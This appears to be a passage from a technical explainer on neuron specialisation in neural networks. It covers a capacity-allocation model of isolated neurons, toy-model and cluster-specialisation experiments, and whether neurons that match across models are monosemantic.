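### A limited budget for clean neurons

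Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model of how a network allocates its neurons. They assume superposition, so most features must share neurons. Each feature $r$ has an isolation score $s_r$, which is the variance the feature contributes to its cleanest neuron divided by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of that neuron's variance.

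The network has a fixed budget for isolation, proportional to its number of neurons, and spends it to maximise the total benefit:

$$\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \leq \kappa N$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant and $w_r$ is the importance of the feature ranked $r$, meaning how much it helps reduce the model's loss. Importance falls with rank as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. The logarithm produces diminishing returns, so raising a score from 0 to 1 helps about seven times as much as raising it from 9 to 10.

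For example, if $\beta = 2$, the first four features have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. A little more isolation for feature $r$ is worth $w_r/(1+s_r)$. The first feature therefore gets the whole budget until its score reaches 3, when further cleaning is worth only 1/4, the same as starting on the second feature. The table shows the best allocation at the three budgets where the next feature is about to receive something:

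| Budget | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.25 | 8 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 18.8 | 15 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each new feature takes more capacity to isolate than the last, because some of the added capacity goes to isolating the more important ones further. There is always a cutoff beyond which features are not isolated at all, and it grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$. An exponent of 0.6 would correspond to a $\beta$ of about 1.7.

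More isolated neurons match better across independently trained models because those models should mix their less important features in different ways. In the model, two neurons for the same feature have a correlation of 0.75 if both have an isolation score of 3, but only 0.2 if both score 0.25. As the budget grows, the matched neurons become cleaner while a growing number of other features remain mixed together, which is the polarisation that Dravid and colleagues found.

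The model assumes that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, that different networks rank the features in roughly the same order, and that training finds something close to the best allocation. The researchers have not derived the last assumption from how training works. They tested the theory in a simulation, but they built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial data. The simulation therefore shows that the matching procedure can recover such a pattern, but it does not show that real networks allocate neurons this way.

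The exponent is weak evidence for the theory because any value below 1 fits some choice of $\beta$. Independently measuring how quickly importance falls with rank would be a better test, since it would fix the exponent in advance. Finding that unmatched neurons are mostly specialised would also count against the theory. Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable suggests that they might be, though so far it rests mainly on an older image network. DINOv3 is already a problem because the theory doesn't account for a change in the training objective.

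Older experiments also suggest that there may be more than one best way to allocate neurons to features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 known features. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate. In one of these networks, 508 of the 512 features had at least one neuron that responded to almost nothing else. Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic, so the specialised share grew with size.

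These results don't refute the capacity model, because Jermyn and colleagues held the number of features fixed and these networks had more neurons than features. But they show how much the capacity model's predictions depend on the assumption that networks keep representing new features as they grow.

### When small networks specialise for a cluster

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies when a neuron specialises if the data fall into distinct groups. Suppose a network has to predict house prices in 25 cities, and a different fact matters in each, such as the distance to the sea in one and the age of the building in another. To predict well, the network has to identify the city and use the right fact, although the data don't label the city.

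In their first experiment, each input was a list of 60 numbers. The first 25 indicated the cluster (the city), the next 25 held one relevant fact for each cluster, and the last 10 were irrelevant. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks with one layer of 4,096 neurons on 500,000 examples. If $w_j$ is the list of a neuron's input weights, its specialisation score is

$$S_j = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{(w_j \cdot \mu_c)^2 + (w_j \cdot v_c)^2}}{\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

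where $\mu_c$ is the direction that identifies cluster $c$ and $v_c$ is the direction of its relevant fact. A neuron counts as specialised if it scores at least 0.9, which means that at least 81% of its squared weight lies along one cluster's two directions. For gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums together, both sets of weights have to pass for the same cluster.

This score describes what a neuron is connected to, not when it fires. Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore calculated a separate monosemanticity score for the specialised neurons: the share of a neuron's total squared activation that comes from its own cluster. These are the results for four types of neuron:

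| Type of neuron | Active neurons | Specialised (% of active) | Over half of activation from own cluster (% of specialised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 |

"Active" neurons are the smallest group that accounts for 99.9% of the total size of the weights, counting both input and output weights. When the researchers gave the weights random directions, almost no neurons passed the 0.9 threshold, so the specialisation came from training.

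The ReLU network had the lowest share of specialised neurons but the largest number of them. About 400 of its neurons passed both tests, compared with about 150 in the GELU network, 170 in the ReGLU network and 100 in the SwiGLU network. Its share is low because it uses far more neurons than the others do. Comparisons of shares across models therefore depend on whether barely used neurons are counted in the total.

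Specialisation also appeared in harder versions with 50 clusters whose directions overlapped. When three facts mattered in each cluster, 95.2% of active ReGLU neurons were specialised, and each of those neurons got over half of its activation from its own cluster. The ReLU share was still only 24.3%.

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with very small starting weights and unlimited data, every neuron aligns with a single cluster early in training. Each neuron's cluster is effectively random, so a network needs more neurons than clusters to reliably cover them all. By their formula, about 200 neurons are enough to cover 25 clusters with 99% probability. They don't prove that each neuron fires only for its own cluster.

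A second theorem shows that, as the number of clusters grows, networks with specialised neurons can learn from far less data than methods that use one set of important directions for all inputs. The proof applies to the best network of limited size and doesn't show that ordinary training will find it. In the experiments, the networks did about as well as the best of these methods when there were one or two clusters, and better when there were more.

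The results also show that a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason neurons mix features. The ReLU network had about 155 active neurons for every cluster, yet 84% of them were not specialised. A shortage may still be the main cause of mixing in language models. The study doesn't show how specialisation changes with size, because every network in the main experiments had the same width.

### Does a match show that a neuron is specialised?

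A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated things, could also recur in other models. In the one-neuron network that Bricken and colleagues describe, the neuron fires on two of four equally common features. If the pair were random in each training run, two runs would produce the same pair one time in six. If one pair reduced the loss more than the others, most runs would produce that pair. Models trained on similar text could share polysemantic neurons for the same reason.

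A specialised neuron can also fail to match. Suppose one model has a neuron for cats, while another has separate neurons for Persian and Siamese cats. If the "cat" neuron matches the "Persian" neuron, the "Siamese" neuron has no match. The share of matched neurons could fall in larger models because each model divides concepts more finely and in its own way. If so, the unmatched neurons should become more selective with size, but in the image models GPT-5.4 judged them to become less selective.

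Matching neurons across models also finds some with a clear function but no obvious topic. Gurnee and colleagues found shared neurons that switch off attention heads, and others that make the model more or less certain about the next token. These neurons may be specialised in their effect on the model, but the texts that activate them might cover a mixture of topics.

Some evidence suggests that matched neurons matter more than others. When Dravid and colleagues set the 2,672 matched neurons in Pythia-160M (about 7% of the total) to zero, the model's predictions were much worse than when they removed the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. They didn't control for how active the neurons were, so part of the difference could come from removing more activity. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* similarly reports that removing all the unshared neurons changed predictions very little.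 But an important neuron isn't necessarily specialised for one concept, because a neuron that does several common jobs would also be important.

Whether an individual neuron counts as "matched" also depends somewhat on the images used. When Dravid and colleagues compared two image models using generated images instead of real photographs, they found 93% as many matches, but the overlap between the two sets of matched neurons was about 0.8. Roughly one in seven of the neurons matched on real photographs lost their match.

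A match raises the odds that a neuron is specialised, but it doesn't identify the concept or rule out that the neuron also responds to a second one. Matching needs no list of concepts, so it is most useful for choosing which neurons to examine. Of the two JavaScript neurons, only the good detector was matched. Repeating that comparison for a hundred concepts would show how much a match raises the odds.
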